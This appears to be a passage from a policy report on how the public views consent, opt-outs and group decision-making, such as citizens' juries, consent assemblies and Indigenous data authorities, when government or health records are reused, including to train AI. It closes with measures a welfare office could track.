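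People judge a consent model differently when they can compare it with others. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of American studies in which slight majorities accepted broad consent when it was the only choice, but only a minority favoured it once tiered or study-by-study consent was also available. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* cites a national survey in which nearly 44% found blanket consent unacceptable. A former claimant who opens the office's letter sees one arrangement, as in the eMERGE experiment, but she starts comparing when a journalist points out that another agency asked for consent first.

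#### Scoring the permission models

In *Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing* (2023), Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a data-sharing arrangement matters to people. They surveyed 5,015 people in 12 European countries in 2020 and 2021. Each person accepted or rejected 16 imaginary cases, which varied in who collected the data, who would use it and why, whether people were informed or asked, and whether a committee reviewed the sharing.

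Information and consent mattered most overall, followed by committee review. Respondents fell into four groups by preference. One group (22%) rejected nearly everything and another (16%) accepted nearly everything. The remaining 62% could be persuaded, some mainly by information and consent and others by the whole arrangement.

The published estimates make it possible to work out roughly how many people would accept each permission model. Within a group, the share accepting is:

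share = 1 / (1 + e^(r − v))

Here v is the sum of the group's scores for the features of the case, and r is its general reluctance to share. Suppose a national authority uses records from hospitals and family doctors to evaluate a service, and a committee reviews the transfer and use. Averaging over the four groups gives:

| What happens to the person | Share who would accept |
|---|---|
| Told and asked for consent | 69% |
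| Told and offered an opt-out | 68% |
| Told only | 55% |
| Not told | 37% |

Telling people about the reuse and letting them refuse raise acceptance the most, while requiring consent instead of offering an opt-out adds almost nothing. Removing committee review from the opt-out model lowers acceptance to 54%, so by this estimate the review adds about as much as the opt-out itself.

Preferences also differed by region, which these averages don't show. About 57% of respondents in northern Europe belonged to groups that preferred an opt-out, whereas all the groups in central Europe preferred consent. Because the respondents were paid survey panelists judging hypothetical cases about health data, the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

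#### Choices with consequences

In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) randomly gave 1,246 patients at two Californian medical centres one of four forms, and the hospitals honoured what patients chose. On the opt-in forms patients ticked what they would share, and on the opt-out forms they unticked what they wouldn't. Some forms listed 18 broad categories and others 59 detailed items.

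Patients were less likely to share each of the 59 items on the opt-in forms. The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but it remained statistically significant for every item except race. The length of the form made little difference, but who would receive the data mattered a lot. While 3.7% of patients refused to share anything with their own hospital, 28.3% refused to share with non-profit institutions and 47.4% with companies.

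Everyone in this analysis had agreed to join the study and received a $10 gift card for completing the form. The experiment therefore measures how a default affects people who are paying attention. The Australian trial with new mothers found a much larger gap between opt-in and opt-out, because most people in both groups did nothing. For the welfare office, the way it treats people who don't respond will matter far more than the layout of the tick boxes.

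#### Donating chatbot conversations in Switzerland

Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, tested consent for AI training directly. Swiss residents asked a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then decided whether to donate the anonymised conversation to train an open-source AI model. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw a label summarising the model and its data, like a nutrition label on food, and whether they could use a dashboard to set limits.

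| What people saw | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|
| Short text only | 90.0% |
| Label | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 93.0% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, but the dashboard did make people feel more in control. Of those who saw it, 67.6% used it to restrict their data to academic research and 68.6% wanted storage in Switzerland or the EU.

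Wildemann and Ambach report strong statistical evidence that the label and dashboard had no effect. That is too confident for a study of 205 people, nearly all of whom agreed to donate. By their own estimate, the dashboard could have roughly halved the odds of donating or quadrupled them.

The 91.7% overall donation rate is also a poor forecast of the rate an agency would get. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. The analysis left out 86 of the 291 people who started, and if all of them had refused, the rate would have been 65%. The donation was simulated, though participants learned this only afterwards. They were also offering only a few questions about public votes that they had typed minutes before, which is much less to give away than ten years of benefit history. The limits they set on use are a more useful finding, because they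 show that people who agree to donate may still refuse to let a company use their data.

### Tax, welfare and police records

Few experiments vary the permission model for tax, welfare or police records. The closest ones vary how a government uses AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers in Stockholm and Gothenburg, used a conjoint design, in which people judge packages of features, to study preferences for regulating AI in policing, workplaces and warfare. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave people in the UK short scenarios about welfare, tax and bail, and measured their trust in government and sense of control. Neither tested views on whether people should have a say in the reuse of their records. *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data* lists an older study that held workshops across the UK in 2013 with 129 members of the public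 about linking government records. Workshops can reveal people's reasons but can't measure how widely they are shared.

The welfare office can't assume that the health figures apply to its own records. In a 2023 Health Foundation survey of 7,100 people, which Understanding Patient Data cites, 69% trusted their GP practice with their data, compared with 34% for national government. Support for a welfare model could therefore be much lower than for a hospital one, even with the same letter and opt-out.

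The office also has to ask the people whose records it would use. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports experiments on using AI to make welfare decisions faster but less accurately. Claimants were more averse to AI than other people, however the system balanced speed and accuracy. They could predict non-claimants' preferences fairly well, but non-claimants had no insight into theirs. A poll of the general public would mostly record the views of people whose records will never be in the training data, and asking them to imagine being claimants wouldn't fix that.

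### Letting a group decide

An agency can ask a group to examine a project and decide on everyone's behalf, instead of collecting individual answers through polls or consent forms. This suits projects where the people in the records have died, moved or never open letters, and projects that could harm a whole group, including members who refused. These arrangements differ mainly in where the deciding group gets its authority.

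| | Who decides | What they decide | Does it bind the agency? | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Citizens' jury** | People whom recruiters choose to resemble the population | Recommendations on a policy or programme | No | Use whatever opt-out the agency offers |
| **Access committee with lay members** | Appointed experts, staff and members of the public | Whether each project should receive data | Depends on its rules; many only advise | The same, unless the committee makes an opt-out a condition |
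| **Consent assembly** (a proposal) | People drawn by lot, balanced by background and views on privacy | Yes, no or yes with conditions, for one purpose | No, but an agency that departs from it should explain why | Undecided; affected groups may get their own assembly |
| **Indigenous data authority** | The nation's government or a body it appoints | Who may collect, hold and use data about its people | Where a law or an agreement makes it binding | Refuse individually, but not override the nation's refusal |

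#### The 2021 juries on pandemic data

During the pandemic, the British government issued temporary notices that allowed the NHS to share confidential patient information without consent. Laverty et al. (2024), in *The power and promise of transparency*, write that there was little public consultation beforehand. A year into the pandemic, three citizens' juries considered what should happen to the data-sharing projects that had followed.

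There were three juries of 18 people, one from Greater Manchester, one from Sussex and one from across England. According to NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, a publicly funded research body that helped to run them, the organisers advertised on job websites, paid £60 a day and matched the jurors to the population on age, sex, ethnicity, education, work and prior views about data sharing. Matching on prior views is a good safeguard, because otherwise the volunteers may be mostly enthusiasts or opponents.

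The juries heard evidence and deliberated for 36 hours over eight days. The University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing* reports that between 87% and 100% of jurors were at least broadly supportive of each project. The strength of their support varied more, which a yes-or-no poll would have missed. For OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse GP records without taking them away, 77% were very much in support, compared with 38% for NHS England's Covid-19 data store.

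Jurors who have listened to witnesses for 36 hours are no longer typical of the public. Their verdict shows what people might think if they had time to hear the evidence, which helps in deciding what is fair but is a poor predictor of how many will opt out. These juries also judged projects that were already running. The welfare office should hold its jury before it copies any claims, while a rejection can still affect the project.

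The office should also recruit more claimants than their share of the population would suggest. If one adult in 20 had recently claimed unemployment benefit, a representative jury of 18 would probably include one claimant, arguing alone against 17 people who can't predict what claimants want. It would be better to give claimants half the seats.

A jury can be fairly cheap. For *Foundations of Fairness*, the organisers held three weekend juries on NHS data partnerships and paid each of the 54 jurors £250, according to Connected by Data. NHS England's recent programme on opt-outs, which *Cohort 3* describes, added a survey and separate work to include more people. The survey is a sensible addition because it lets an agency check whether a small group's conclusions make sense to a larger one.

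#### Lay members on access committees

An access committee can examine every project, including the actual list of data and the name of the contractor. A jury meets only once, and if it is considering a general policy, it usually can't see those details. In the European experiment, people valued a review almost regardless of what else happened to their data.

The weakness of relying on lay members is that they are usually a minority among specialists and the agency appoints them. They may also see only what the agency sends them. Members of the public took part in approving the Foresight model, yet the GPs' representatives learned about it too late. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data advises NHS England, which makes the decision.

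The welfare office could give its committee more weight by reserving a third of the seats for former claimants, publishing the minutes and letting the committee suspend a project. It should also publish every case in which it overrules the committee. If the committee lacks such powers, the office benefits from the lay members' reputations and gives them little in return.

#### The proposed consent assemblies

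Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose that assemblies of randomly chosen people should decide on consent for everybody. They build on citizens' assemblies, for which organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and draw 30 to 200 members from those who accept. An assembly would work like this:

1. A regulator or company submits a written request that describes the data processing, the reasons for it and the likely effects.
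2. A neutral body, perhaps the data protection authority, selects the members.
3. Members learn about the project from the company, independent lawyers, technical experts and campaigners.
4. They debate one purpose at a time, such as training a model to predict unemployment.
5. They accept, reject or set conditions, such as which organisations may use the data and for how long.
6. A new assembly with different members meets if the technology or the law changes.

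Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward. Groups with particular reasons to worry could hold their own assembly, whose decision would apply to them. In one of the paper's invented examples, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photos that people uploaded to other websites. The assembly refuses because the people who accepted the original terms couldn't have foreseen this use. The same argument would apply to a welfare office that asked to train on old claims.

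No such assembly has met, so there is no evidence on whether the public would accept its decisions. Under the 75% rule, a project favoured by 60% of members would be neither accepted nor rejected, so the office would also need a rule for such cases. The safest rule would be to treat the project as rejected.

Small assemblies would also be rather unreliable. Suppose 80% of the population would support a project after the same deliberation. A randomly drawn assembly of 100 would fall short of 75% support about 9% of the time, and one of 30 about 24% of the time. Debate may reduce this problem, since members tend to converge. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which nine out of ten proposals won more than 70% support.

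An assembly's approval wouldn't count as consent under the GDPR. Kyi and colleagues suggest starting with codes of conduct and perhaps adding a new legal ground later. This matters less for the welfare office, whose legal ground is the public task. It could treat the assembly as an extra safeguard and still let individuals opt out, including the 25% who were outvoted.

#### Indigenous data authority

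First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s, after decades of research about their communities over which they had little say. Under these principles, a First Nation owns information about its community collectively, controls how others collect and use it, can get access to it wherever it is held, and should hold it physically or through a body it trusts. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for Indigenous peoples everywhere. They were a response to open-data rules that made sharing easier but did not address who benefits.

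A First Nation has authority because it governs itself. Unlike a jury, it does not need to resemble the population, so the decision belongs to the nation even if a representative sample of its members would have chosen differently. In the Havasupai case in Arizona, for example, research on the tribe's origins affected every member, including those who had never given blood, so individual signatures could not settle whether it should go ahead.

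Neither set of principles is law, so they bind an agency only through legislation, a research policy or an agreement with the nation. Possession is the hardest principle for a welfare office to meet, because the office holds the claims in its own database. The office could agree not to extract members' claims without the nation's approval, and let the nation's own analysts work on them.

A member who wants her claim used can't overrule the nation's refusal, but if the nation agrees, she should still be able to refuse for herself. The office needs to know whose claims are covered, which is difficult because many members live far from their community or are missing from official membership lists. Asking about membership also means collecting more sensitive data. The nation should decide who counts as a member, rather than the office.

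### Measures to track before and after launch

The welfare office should start measuring before it announces the project, because it can't reconstruct the earlier level of trust afterwards.

| What to measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the office | Survey former claimants, current claimants and people who have never claimed | Repeat the same questions every six months |
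| Understanding of the choice | Ask people what an opt-out would stop | Ask people whether they have opted out and, with their permission, check the register |
| Effect of bad news | Show a random half of the sample a critical news story, then ask everyone about opting out | Record opt-outs by day alongside press coverage |
| Dealings with the office | Count new claims, unanswered questions on forms and complaints | Compare areas that have had the letter with areas that haven't |
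| Group decisions | Publish the recommendations | Publish which ones the office followed, with reasons for the rest |

To detect a fall in trust from 58% to 52%, the office would need to survey about 1,100 people in each group in each wave. A test using real letters needs more people because few opt out. The office would have to send each version to about 8,100 people to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% opt-out rate from a 6% one. An office with a million former claimants could afford that, and the test would record people's actual choices rather than their survey answers.

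The comparison in the fourth row is the most valuable because it can show whether people are avoiding the office. The office could send the letters to a randomly chosen half of its districts in March and to the rest in September. If new claims fell by 3% in the March districts and stayed level in the others, the letter would be a likely cause, since a change in the job market should affect both groups. The office would need enough districts to distinguish the difference from ordinary variation, and a national newspaper story would spoil the comparison by reaching both groups at once.

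Before launch, the office should also publish the results that would make it pause, such as a fall of five points in claimants' trust or a 2% drop in claims in the districts that received the letter. Setting these limits early would make it harder to explain away a bad result later.
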